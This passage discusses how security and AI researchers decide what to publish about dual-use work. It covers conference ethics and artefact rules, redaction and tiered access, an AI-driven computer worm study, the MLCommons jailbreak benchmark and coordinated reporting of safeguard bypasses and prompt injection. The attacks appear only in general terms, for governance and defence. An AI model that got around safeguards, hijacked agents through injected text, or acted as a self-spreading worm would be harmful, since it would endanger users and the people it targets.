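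A paper does not need a defensive purpose. Under the guidelines, authors should think broadly about how faster ways of finding vulnerabilities help both defenders and attackers. General scientific benefits can count in a paper's favour even if no defender has agreed to use the results.

### How a paper can fail

The chairs can reject the chatbot paper without sending it to reviewers if the ethics appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. If they do send it on, the reviewers assess its ethics along with its technical quality. They may reject a paper whose authors did not tell the responsible companies about a vulnerability before submission and gave no convincing reason.

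Researchers who discover afterwards that their work caused harm should say so and describe what they did to repair it, though this does not guarantee that their paper will be accepted. USENIX calls it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write up how others might avoid it.

Authors also have less opportunity than before to correct a problem. In 2025, reviewers could ask for revisions when authors had not disclosed a flaw. The 2026 conference has abolished major revisions and allows at most two weeks of supervised changes to accepted papers. If the chatbot team needs several months to deal with an ethical problem, it will probably have to submit to a later conference.

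Under USENIX's instructions to authors, accepted papers keep the ethics appendix in their published version. Other researchers can therefore read the ethical argument and disagree with it, which they couldn't do when authors discussed ethics only in private correspondence with reviewers.

### The duty to share research material

The chatbot team has a second problem, because USENIX Security also requires researchers to share their artefacts, which are the datasets, code and other materials that readers need to evaluate the paper's claims. The conference introduced this policy in 2025 to make results easier to reproduce. In 2026, authors must share their artefacts when they submit the paper, so that reviewers can use them.

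Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper faces immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, if its authors do not share their artefacts publicly and permanently. Applied without exceptions, this rule would force the team to publish the requests that get round the chatbots' safeguards, so the paper could not be non-operational.

The 2026 rules allow exceptions, which authors must justify in a separate "Open Science" appendix. The call for papers gives three examples of acceptable reasons: licensing restrictions, possible harm from study subjects, and the need to stop people using an attack before defences are in place. USENIX's call for artefacts also mentions confidentiality agreements and zero-day exploits, which use flaws that nobody has yet repaired.

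The reviewers decide whether a reason for withholding material is good enough. If they decide it isn't, the authors must hand over the material or the conference will reject the paper. An exception covers only the sensitive part, so the chatbot team might withhold its successful requests but would still have to share the code that calculated the success rates.

USENIX recommends that authors deposit sensitive material in a permanent archive that lets them approve each request for access. They have to keep everything else public, or the conference will withdraw its acceptance of the paper.

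The artefact committee can also test material that never becomes public. At least two members examine each submission, treat it as confidential, and may not keep any part of it afterwards. This gives readers some assurance that a withheld attack works as the paper claims. Readers have to trust the committee, but its members have less stake in the result than the authors do.

The exception for attacks that still lack a defence works best when a fix is expected. The chatbot team could release its requests once the developers had blocked them. The exception is harder to apply to an autonomous hacking agent, for which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that no single fix exists. Researchers who built such an agent could ask to withhold it indefinitely, since the call lists its reasons for withholding only as examples, but the reviewers would have to agree.

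Authors who only need more time before publication can ask for an embargo. Papers from the first cycle normally appear online in early 2026, after the final versions are due in January. An embargo delays a paper's release until the conference opens on 12 August.

The policy seems to have made sharing much more common. *USENIX Security*, an online tally, lists 142 available artefacts for 2024 and 394 for 2025, the first year the policy required sharing. The tally does not show how many authors asked for an exception or how often reviewers refused one.

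### Rules at other conferences

As of early 2026, USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences that required an ethics section in every paper, according to Hantke and colleagues. ACM CCS was moving towards the same approach. Its 2026 paper template includes a separate ethics section and refers authors to the USENIX policy.

| Conference in 2026 | Ethics section | Who examines concerns |
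|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required in every paper | Ethics committee |
| IEEE S&P | Not required in every paper | Ethics committee |
| NDSS | Not required in every paper | Ethics committee |
| ACM CCS | Separate section, follows USENIX policy | Chairs of each subject track |

ACM CCS states that approval from an ethics board is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show that research was ethical. The conferences also differ on sharing artefacts. IEEE S&P strongly encourages sharing for accepted papers but does not require it, which leaves researchers freer to withhold a dangerous tool.

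These differences let a paper rejected by one conference appear at another. One person interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had seen this happen after a rejection on ethical grounds. Two others were less worried, because papers in less prestigious venues do little for a researcher's career. That may deter academics from resubmitting elsewhere, but attackers can still use methods published in those venues.

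Much AI safety research goes to machine-learning conferences instead, and the two largest have lighter rules. In 2025, NeurIPS required a checklist in which authors answer set questions and briefly justify their answers, and it rejected papers without review if they lacked one. Some questions cover safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, effects on society, and approval from an ethics board. Answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers.

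ICML asked for an impact statement in 2025 but let authors use a standard sentence if they thought nothing needed highlighting. In that sentence, authors state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight. A paper on safeguard bypasses should include more than that, but reviewers have to notice if it doesn't.

### Rejections after the 2025 rule

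Many authors were unprepared for the first USENIX Security deadline at which an ethics section was mandatory. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in that cycle, mainly because they lacked this section.

Across both 2025 cycles, the conference's chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The chairs published this count, and Doupé (2025) quoted it in the talk *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. It covers every kind of breach, including wrong formatting, and doesn't separate out those that concerned ethics.

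The two accounts are compatible. If the 245 rejections were more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second cycle would then have had more than 1,160 submissions and a rejection rate of about 9% or less. Authors had probably learned to include the section by then. USENIX had also listed the separate ethics and open-science sections among the main changes in its revised instructions.

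These were administrative rejections, so they do not mean that a fifth of the papers described unethical research. They show that a conference can quickly make researchers write about ethics, but they provide little evidence about whether the researchers think harder about it.

More than half of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. One interviewee said that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work, which would be a reason to require an ethics section in every paper.

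Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement, largely because of the automatic rejections. Half the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year. Two questioned whether the effort was worthwhile when few submissions had ever raised serious ethical concerns.

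The interviewees rated several proposed improvements on a scale of one to five. Bringing outside ethics experts into the committees scored 4.6, as did teaching material for particular research methods. A single committee for all four conferences scored 4.0, although people doubted it was practical. A badge for papers with especially thorough ethical reasoning scored only 2.45, because interviewees thought ethics too subjective to grade. The researchers had told them to ignore feasibility, so the scores probably overstate how popular the proposals would be in practice. People who agree to an interview about ethics are also likely to care more about it than their colleagues do.

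### What researchers wrote before it was compulsory

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, just before the mandate. Of these, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, 270 had a dedicated ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the paper.

Papers were much more likely to discuss ethics when they covered the kind of research that ethics boards review. Of the 116 papers on studies involving people, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (about 21%) of the 1,038 papers without human participants.

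Most of the 839 papers presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods of detecting vulnerabilities rather than specific flaws. Mathematical proofs may raise few ethical questions, but methods of detecting vulnerabilities raise more because attackers can use them to choose targets.

Papers that addressed ethics often concentrated on procedure. Vulnerability disclosure came up in 257 papers, while 159 (14%) discussed how to limit harm or balance it against benefits. Only 36 named *The Menlo Report*, although three of the four conferences recommended it. The counts cover only what papers reported, so if a team debated ethics for months but left the discussion out, its paper would be among the 839 without one.

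The researchers also interviewed 24 people who work on security and privacy to learn how they make these decisions. Most found ethics hard to define, and many described it as balancing possible harm against possible benefit. One thought it might even be unethical "to not do a little harm" if a great deal of good would result. That view could justify both a valuable test on a live system and the Minnesota experiment, and the interviewees had no common method for telling such cases apart.

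### Mandatory dual-use review in the life sciences

American biologists who work on dangerous pathogens face a review that directly considers how their results could be used. In May 2024, the White House science office issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, which took effect a year later for federally funded research.

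Dangerous research triggers the review even if it has no human participants. The policy lists biological agents and toxins, and experimental outcomes of concern, such as making a pathogen more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. An experiment needs closer review if it uses a listed agent or toxin and could reasonably be expected to produce a listed outcome. A second, stricter category covers work that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

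The scientist in charge assesses the project first. A committee at the institution, called an institutional review entity, checks that assessment and helps write a plan to reduce the risks. The government agency funding the research then reviews the case and must approve the plan before the work goes ahead. Projects in the stricter category also go to a panel of experts at the federal department level.

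An institution that breaks the rules can lose funding for the project, and possibly for its other life-science research. This is a heavier penalty than rejection by a conference, and the government can apply it while an experiment is still being planned.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or transmissible in ways that could have serious consequences for society. It also ended federal support for such research in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

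The order also made the penalties harsher. Under the grant terms it prescribed, a violation could make the recipient ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, and the government could treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. The order stops a whole class of research that the 2024 policy would have reviewed case by case, so a laboratory that has followed the 2024 procedure can no longer assume that its project may go ahead.

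A similar system for AI would cover the version of the fraud study in which a language model replaces the volunteers, because the review would depend on what the study could produce. But the list of triggers would be difficult to write. A pathogen's properties stay roughly the same from year to year, whereas an AI prototype that is harmless today may become dangerous when someone connects it to a newer model.

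The life-science rules also work mainly because the government pays for the research. The 2025 order recognised this limit and called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding. AI companies pay for most of their own work, so a rule enforced through grants would cover university researchers but not the companies with the most capable models.

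## What do researchers leave out of a published study?

Ethics reviewers can ask a team to consider misuse, but someone still has to decide which examples, settings and files to leave out of the paper. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measure how well chatbots resist known safeguard bypasses. They work with MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. They ask whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The details they consider operational are exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code, procedures for transforming one prompt into another, and detailed settings.

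In the invented fraud study, readers believed 60 in 100 of the aided messages. Publishing that result would not help a fraudster write a message. Naming the tone that worked best would help a little, and publishing the request that produced the best message would help much more. A program that filled in each victim's name and sent the request automatically would help even someone who writes badly.

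How much a detail matters also depends on what else an attacker needs. A fraudster needs little besides words and an email account, but someone who has read how to make a dangerous substance may still lack the materials, equipment and practice. Maple and colleagues therefore consider whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources before deciding what to release.

### Totals, redaction, controlled access and delay

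Many teams publish totals instead of examples. Readers can then check the sample size, the arithmetic and whether the conclusions follow from the numbers, but not whether the team counted each item correctly. The automated judges in the MLCommons study tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. The researchers discovered this by comparing the judges' decisions with those of human raters, which a reader who saw only the totals could not have done.

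Averages can also hide large differences between models. Across the eight models that MLCommons tested, the share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for ordinary prompts to 18.65% for prompts that included a bypass. But the three smallest models had an average increase of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the average increase for the other five must have been roughly zero.

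Redaction removes particular words, steps or settings from a paper. Readers can still follow the reasoning and see what kind of example the team used, but they can't repeat the experiment exactly. A skilled reader may be able to work out the missing details, and the gaps show which parts the researchers thought most useful to an attacker. The team also has to remove the same details from every other version, including slides, early drafts and the code repository.

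Under controlled access, vetted people can repeat the work with the sensitive material and report whether the findings hold up, but everyone else has to trust them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter access to biological research software where the risk is higher, and the same principle could apply to a study's data. A proposal in *Science* would similarly sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels".

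Access is of little use if nobody repeats the study. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample was small, and Navaie coded it alone.

A team that delays release can eventually let everyone check the work, but until then readers lack the evidence and other defenders can't build on it. Delay is most useful when something will change in the meantime, such as users receiving a fix. If nothing is likely to change, the team will face the same decision later.

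Researchers can make a delayed release more trustworthy by publishing a "hash" of each file straight away. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the file is released, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the team hasn't changed the data, though a match doesn't show that the original data were correct.

### A proposed disclosure ladder

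Navaie combines these methods in a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, L0 to L3, and compares the approach to medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how to make the drug.

Suppose that a university team has written 400 questions to test whether chatbots give dangerous help with biology. Experts have written a model answer to each question, and the team has recorded the replies of six chatbots. It has also found a way of rewording questions that gets past some of the chatbots' safeguards. (The dataset is invented.) The ladder might apply like this:

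| Level | What Navaie proposes | In the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data that the law allows, total results | Scoring program, number of questions on each topic, each chatbot's score |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details | Thirty sample questions with key terms removed |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders on agreed terms | All questions, model answers and replies, for teams repeating the test |
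| L3: delayed release | Existence of the material and reason for the delay now, the material later | The rewording technique, once developers have blocked it |

The model answers are the most dangerous part, because together they could serve as a manual. The questions carry some risk even without answers, since specialists may have chosen them to cover the steps where amateurs usually fail. Delaying publication makes sense only for the rewording technique, which, unlike the model answers, will probably become less dangerous after the developers respond.

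L2 limits who can see something and L3 limits when, so a team could use both for the same file. A higher number therefore doesn't always mean a more severe restriction.

Navaie would also set stricter requirements for some claims than for others. A researcher who is only exploring an idea would label guesses as such and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone claiming that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need independent testing and would have to use the ladder for anything withheld. The strictest requirements would apply to claims that a company or government uses to justify deploying a system.

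### Who would decide, and how others could object

A team that sets its own restrictions may withhold too much to hide weak results, or too little to get attention. Navaie therefore proposes that a committee decide on each restriction. The committee would include the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject.

Companies and research institutes could use their own safety team instead of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but they would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify deployment, Navaie wants a permanent body, similar to an ethics board, that keeps minutes.

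The committee would complete and sign a five-part template. For the full set of questions and model answers, it might read:

- **Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?** A person with some laboratory training could use the answers as a guide, and might harm many people.
- **How plausible is this, and how bad would it be?** It is unlikely, but the harm could be severe.
- **What could reduce the risk?** Removing the answers would help, but outside teams need them to grade replies.
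- **Which level applies?** L2.
- **When will the committee reconsider?** On 1 November 2027, or sooner if the same material appears in standard textbooks.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The team therefore has to justify withholding something and can't just write "information hazard".

A public log would then record the level, the date for reconsidering it, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. Navaie hopes that people will reason more carefully if their names are on the decision. Publishing the names could also make experts reluctant to serve, particularly if they expect harassment from people who want the material.

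Anyone could appeal by arguing that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsidering has passed. Suppose another university objects that 60 of the 400 questions deal only with ordinary laboratory safety. A second committee would have to review the case, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the first decision. It could release those 60 questions and keep the other 340 under L2.

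Someone who appeals without seeing the withheld questions may struggle to show that they are harmless. Appeals can also only challenge restrictions, so a person who thinks the team is about to publish too much has no equivalent procedure, and an appeal after publication would come too late.

All of this is a proposal. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight well-known alignment papers, and a second person scored three of them. The two scorers agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests different people can use the system consistently, but it is little evidence of whether a committee would make good decisions. Navaie calls for a trial comparing projects under the new rules with similar projects under existing ones, and writes that until then nobody should treat the code as a validated intervention.

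Navaie also expects voluntary adoption to be difficult, because a laboratory that adopts the rules alone takes on reviews and paperwork that its competitors avoid. Conferences, funders or regulators could remove that disadvantage by imposing the same requirements on everyone.

### Bird flu papers, 2011–2012

Biologists tried combining redaction with controlled access long before Navaie's proposal. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

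In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not require this, but the journals delayed publication while governments and scientists discussed what to do.

The recommendation depended on sharing the missing details with people who needed them, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay.

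The board considered revised versions in March and changed its mind, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and it granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The dispute therefore delayed publication but led to no lasting redaction. Its effects on research lasted longer. In January 2012, flu scientists began a voluntary pause on this type of experiment. It was initially set for 60 days but continued for about a year. In March 2012, the US government also introduced a policy on dual-use research, an early version of the rules that biologists later worked under.

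### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI decided for itself what to withhold about GPT-2, its text generator. In February 2019 it released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, the company worked with outside researchers and looked for signs of misuse. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

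That result has at least two explanations. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very useful to criminals. The Brown University students had published their replication in August, so the full model's abilities were partly available before OpenAI released it. A staged release lets a developer see how people use the weaker versions, but not how they would have used the strongest one.

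### DNA screening, 2025

Unlike the bird flu papers, a later biology project had an organisation ready to control access. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. In late 2023, a Microsoft team found that AI design tools could generate altered versions of toxins such as ricin that the screening software missed. The team worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins.

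Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, says in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team treated the weakness like an unrepaired software flaw. It worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and waited to publish until improved screening was in wide use. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the team tested software from four developers. The programs at first failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, but after the improvements each missed only a few percent.

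The team then consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and others wanted more restraint. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code.

Researchers can ask for that material through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. They give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to software that could be used to repeat the work. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

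IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews. Without these provisions, controlled access can fail because a researcher who promises to answer requests may change jobs or run out of money.

Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. His account comes from the company that led the project, and it leaves out how many people have applied and how many IBBIS has refused. Those numbers would help show whether qualified critics can get the data. The improved software still missed a small share of sequences, which is a good reason to keep some of the data restricted, since a full list could show an attacker what to order.

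### The AI worm paper, June 2026

Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge studied whether AI could direct a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Unlike the DNA team, which could wait for better screening before publishing, they had no single fix to wait for. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) put their discussion of misuse before the introduction of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, and modelled it on the ethics guidelines of USENIX Security 2026.

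When building the worm, the researchers left out features that would help it hide unless they were necessary to demonstrate the threat. This is a stronger protection than redaction, because nobody can leak or steal a feature that doesn't exist. However, defenders learn less about a worm that does try to hide.

The team asked the University of Toronto for guidance and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced the team's plans for containment, access and publication, but according to the paper, the researchers themselves made the final judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* adds that the team shared the work only after removing information that could help attackers.

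The public version of Guan and colleagues' study of an AI-driven worm omits the structure of the AI agent's reasoning, the tools it could use, and experimental details such as machine names. The team also withheld the name of the language model, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). For each detail, they considered how much removing it would limit other researchers' understanding of the threat.

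The paper's warning depends partly on the claim that an attacker could use a free model that runs on a single graphics processor. Because the paper withholds the model's name, readers can't test that model themselves or find out how it compares with newer ones. But publishing the name would save an attacker the trouble of trying many models.

The team planned to release its test environment when the paper was formally published, so that others could evaluate defences without having the worm. Only the team had access to the worm itself. In June, the university was still working out how to vet outside researchers who wanted it for defensive work, and the paper was still in peer review. Readers therefore learned about the threat before independent researchers had a settled way to check it.

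The paper attracted headlines around the world. In *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, defended the decision to publish. The team wanted to give defenders a head start against threats that it believes others are developing privately. Papernot also argued that universities are well placed to test powerful systems and report the results honestly because they are independent of AI companies.

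Mike Wilkes, a security chief at the company Aikido, says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that if a defender has thought of such a worm, an attacker has probably started building one. If he is right, withholding the details will delay only less skilled attackers, though that could still be worthwhile.

Guan and colleagues had to develop new procedures with their university because no suitable ones existed. They recommend common criteria for what to redact, drawing on biosecurity and on how security researchers report software flaws. They also want independent experts to review the containment of such experiments separately from the scientific results.

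### Policies that come before the results

Some research groups have tried to avoid improvising by setting a general rule in advance. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studied the theory of safe AI, announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Researchers would publish a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

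MIRI mainly worried that a better understanding of intelligence might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe, a different kind of misuse from the fraud and worm examples. Its researchers also thought they would work more freely if they didn't have to consider at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

MIRI's default requires a justification for publishing, whereas Navaie's proposal requires a committee to justify each restriction. MIRI's policy protects against careless publication, but it also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes or building on partial results. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its new research had made less progress than it had hoped, and outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge why.

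Conjecture, a London AI company, published an information-hazard policy in 2022 that assigns each project one of three disclosure levels. Public information can be shared with anyone, private information only within a particular group, and secret information only with named individuals. Like MIRI, the company was concerned about speeding up the development of powerful AI.

The three levels protect information inside the company as well as when it publishes. Leaks are less likely when fewer people know about a project, but colleagues who don't know about it can't point out its flaws. Publishing the policy lets outsiders see what the company has promised, but they can't easily check whether its staff follow it.

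The policies of MIRI and Conjecture concern ideas that may help almost any AI developer. Redacting prompts or delaying publication until a flaw is fixed would do little to contain such ideas, because the general insight is the hazard. Both groups therefore decided who should hear about an idea. This is harder to enforce than a rule about files, because people can't easily stop using an insight when they move to another employer.

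A more recent written policy for MLCommons benchmarks covers how MLCommons notifies companies before publishing their results, when a company may decline publication, and how MLCommons names systems whose results it withholds. In the October 2026 study, all eight models were open-weight, so a provider could refuse only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### Tests that lose value when people can see them

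The MLCommons study has to protect its questions because, unlike the worm, they are part of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. If the exact questions are public, a developer can train a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. The model's score then improves, but it remains vulnerable to slightly different questions. This can also happen by accident, when a developer collects training data from the web and the test is in it.

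Some researchers accept this risk to make tests easy to reproduce. JailbreakBench, another test of safeguard bypasses, requires people who submit attacks to share them openly. MLCommons' general safety test instead divides its questions into a public practice set and a private official set, so developers can see what kind of question to expect but can't train on the ones that determine their grade.

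For the safeguard-bypass benchmark, MLCommons divides its material as follows:

| Subject | Public | Only for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Each system's overall result, and results by type of harm for all systems combined | Each system's results by type of harm and type of attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, exact prompts and code |
| Automated judge | Scoring rules, stages and error rates | The models it uses, their prompts and decision thresholds |

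Maple and colleagues withheld details of the judge because a developer could use them to train a model to satisfy it. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and assessed each piece of information by the worst realistic harm it could cause rather than the harm they thought most likely.

This approach led to different plans for two of the most serious subjects. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, the researchers expect never to publish anything more detailed than results for all systems combined, because an attacker could use results for each system to choose the weakest one. They initially gave child sexual exploitation equally close scrutiny, but child-safety experts advised them that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in a later version.

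MLCommons withheld the sensitive results in October because they weren't accurate enough. A member organisation had suggested publishing such results only with margins of error, and the researchers agreed. The automated judge still made more mistakes than they wanted, and the benchmark had only 24 original questions for each type of harm.

If a model gives unsafe replies to six of 24 questions, its measured rate is 25%, with an approximate 95% margin of error of 17 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Rewording the same 24 questions with eleven attacks produces more replies, but those replies are related, so they reduce the uncertainty less than new questions would.

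The restriction also spares developers some embarrassing comparisons, which may be part of the reason for it, since many of the researchers work for technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. This is less worrying because MLCommons publishes each system's overall score and has committed to publishing more detailed results once they are accurate enough. Outside review would reassure readers more. MLCommons keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, and by October a member organisation had reviewed how it implemented the attacks.

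Researchers can delay publishing a software flaw until it is fixed, but a test needs a different kind of delay. Even if developers block every attack in a benchmark, publishing the questions would make them less useful for testing the next model. MLCommons could reasonably keep a harmless question secret while the test is in use and release it after replacing it. Questions about weapons might need to stay private even after the test is retired.

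## When are flaws reported to the developer?

Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed only helps if the developer knows about the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports it to the developer first, and they agree on when to tell the public. Software companies have worked this way for decades. Large AI companies follow a similar process for ordinary security flaws, but researchers who find a way to bypass a model's safeguards often have nowhere to report it.

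### Disclosure in ordinary software

Imagine that a researcher finds a way to read other customers' files in an app. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (2025), which covers flaws of this kind in the company's own products, follows the usual steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days.
2. The company's security team confirms that the flaw exists and judges how serious it is.
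3. The company works on a repair, and both sides keep the details confidential in the meantime.
4. Once there is a repair or an adequate stopgap, the two sides agree on a timetable for publication. The company credits the researcher on request.

For important flaws in software it distributes, OpenAI also adds entries to CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that helps other companies track the same flaws. It generally doesn't do this for flaws on its own servers.

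OpenAI's policy sets no limit on how long the third step can last. Under older norms, researchers stayed silent for only a few months and then published, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). During those months, they could still warn other affected companies privately. When a flaw affects several companies, the coordination centre CERT/CC can take the report, arrange repairs with all of them and then publish an advisory. CERT/CC has done this since 1988, and it prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

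### Where AI models differ

A flaw in one AI model often exists in others too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" bypasses in two of four leading models. These bypasses work across many kinds of harmful request. A conscientious researcher might need to report such a flaw to a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

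Repairs are also less certain. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so the source of a flaw is harder to identify. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's view that fully preventing safeguard bypasses "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because people can still find another class after one is blocked.

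Many AI flaws are harmful behaviours rather than security holes. Another reason Google gives for rejecting reports of bypasses is that a bypass affects only the user's own session. This makes sense if the aim is to protect customers from one another, but less sense for fraud or weapons, where the user is the attacker and the victims are outside the session.

A model may also answer the same request differently each time, so the developer may be unable to reproduce what the researcher saw. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026) therefore accepts reports of "prompt injection", in which text written by an attacker takes control of someone else's AI agent, only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating one-off results, but it can exclude dangerous flaws. If an attack works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it on ten people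 has a 97% chance of at least one success.

Piao and colleagues examined how 264 AI companies handled flaw reporting in 2025. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Nine policies accepted reports of unauthorised access to data and none excluded them. Of the 11 that mentioned safeguard bypasses, only three accepted them. Companies were therefore most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resembled the security flaws they already knew how to handle.

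### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 researchers and practitioners, proposed a reporting system designed for AI. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarised the proposal in a shorter article, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

The system starts with a standard form. The researcher names the AI system, records when the flaw appeared, explains how to reproduce it, says which policy it violates and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. For harmful outputs, the researcher should also state how often they occur. A developer who reads that an attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts, for example, knows not to dismiss the report after one failed attempt to reproduce it.

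As in the 2024 proposal, developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed their rules for testing. They would also publish a disclosure policy that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and run a reporting system that, unlike an ordinary email address, would let researchers discuss the fix while staying anonymous. The proposal also recommends "flaw bounties", which would extend the rewards companies already pay for security flaws to other kinds of flaw.

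A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then send each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, companies that build apps on their models, hosting services and government agencies. The researcher often cannot do this alone, because companies do not always reveal which model their product uses. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the waiting period before publication and help settle requests to extend it.

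### FLARE-AI

Some of the same people have since built part of this system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously.

Their own form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material, since even possessing it may be a crime. Otherwise, the researcher can download the finished report or choose who should receive it.

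CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Its experts review a report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. FLARE-AI therefore supplies the standard form and routes reports, while an established organisation does some of the work that the proposal gave to a new centre.

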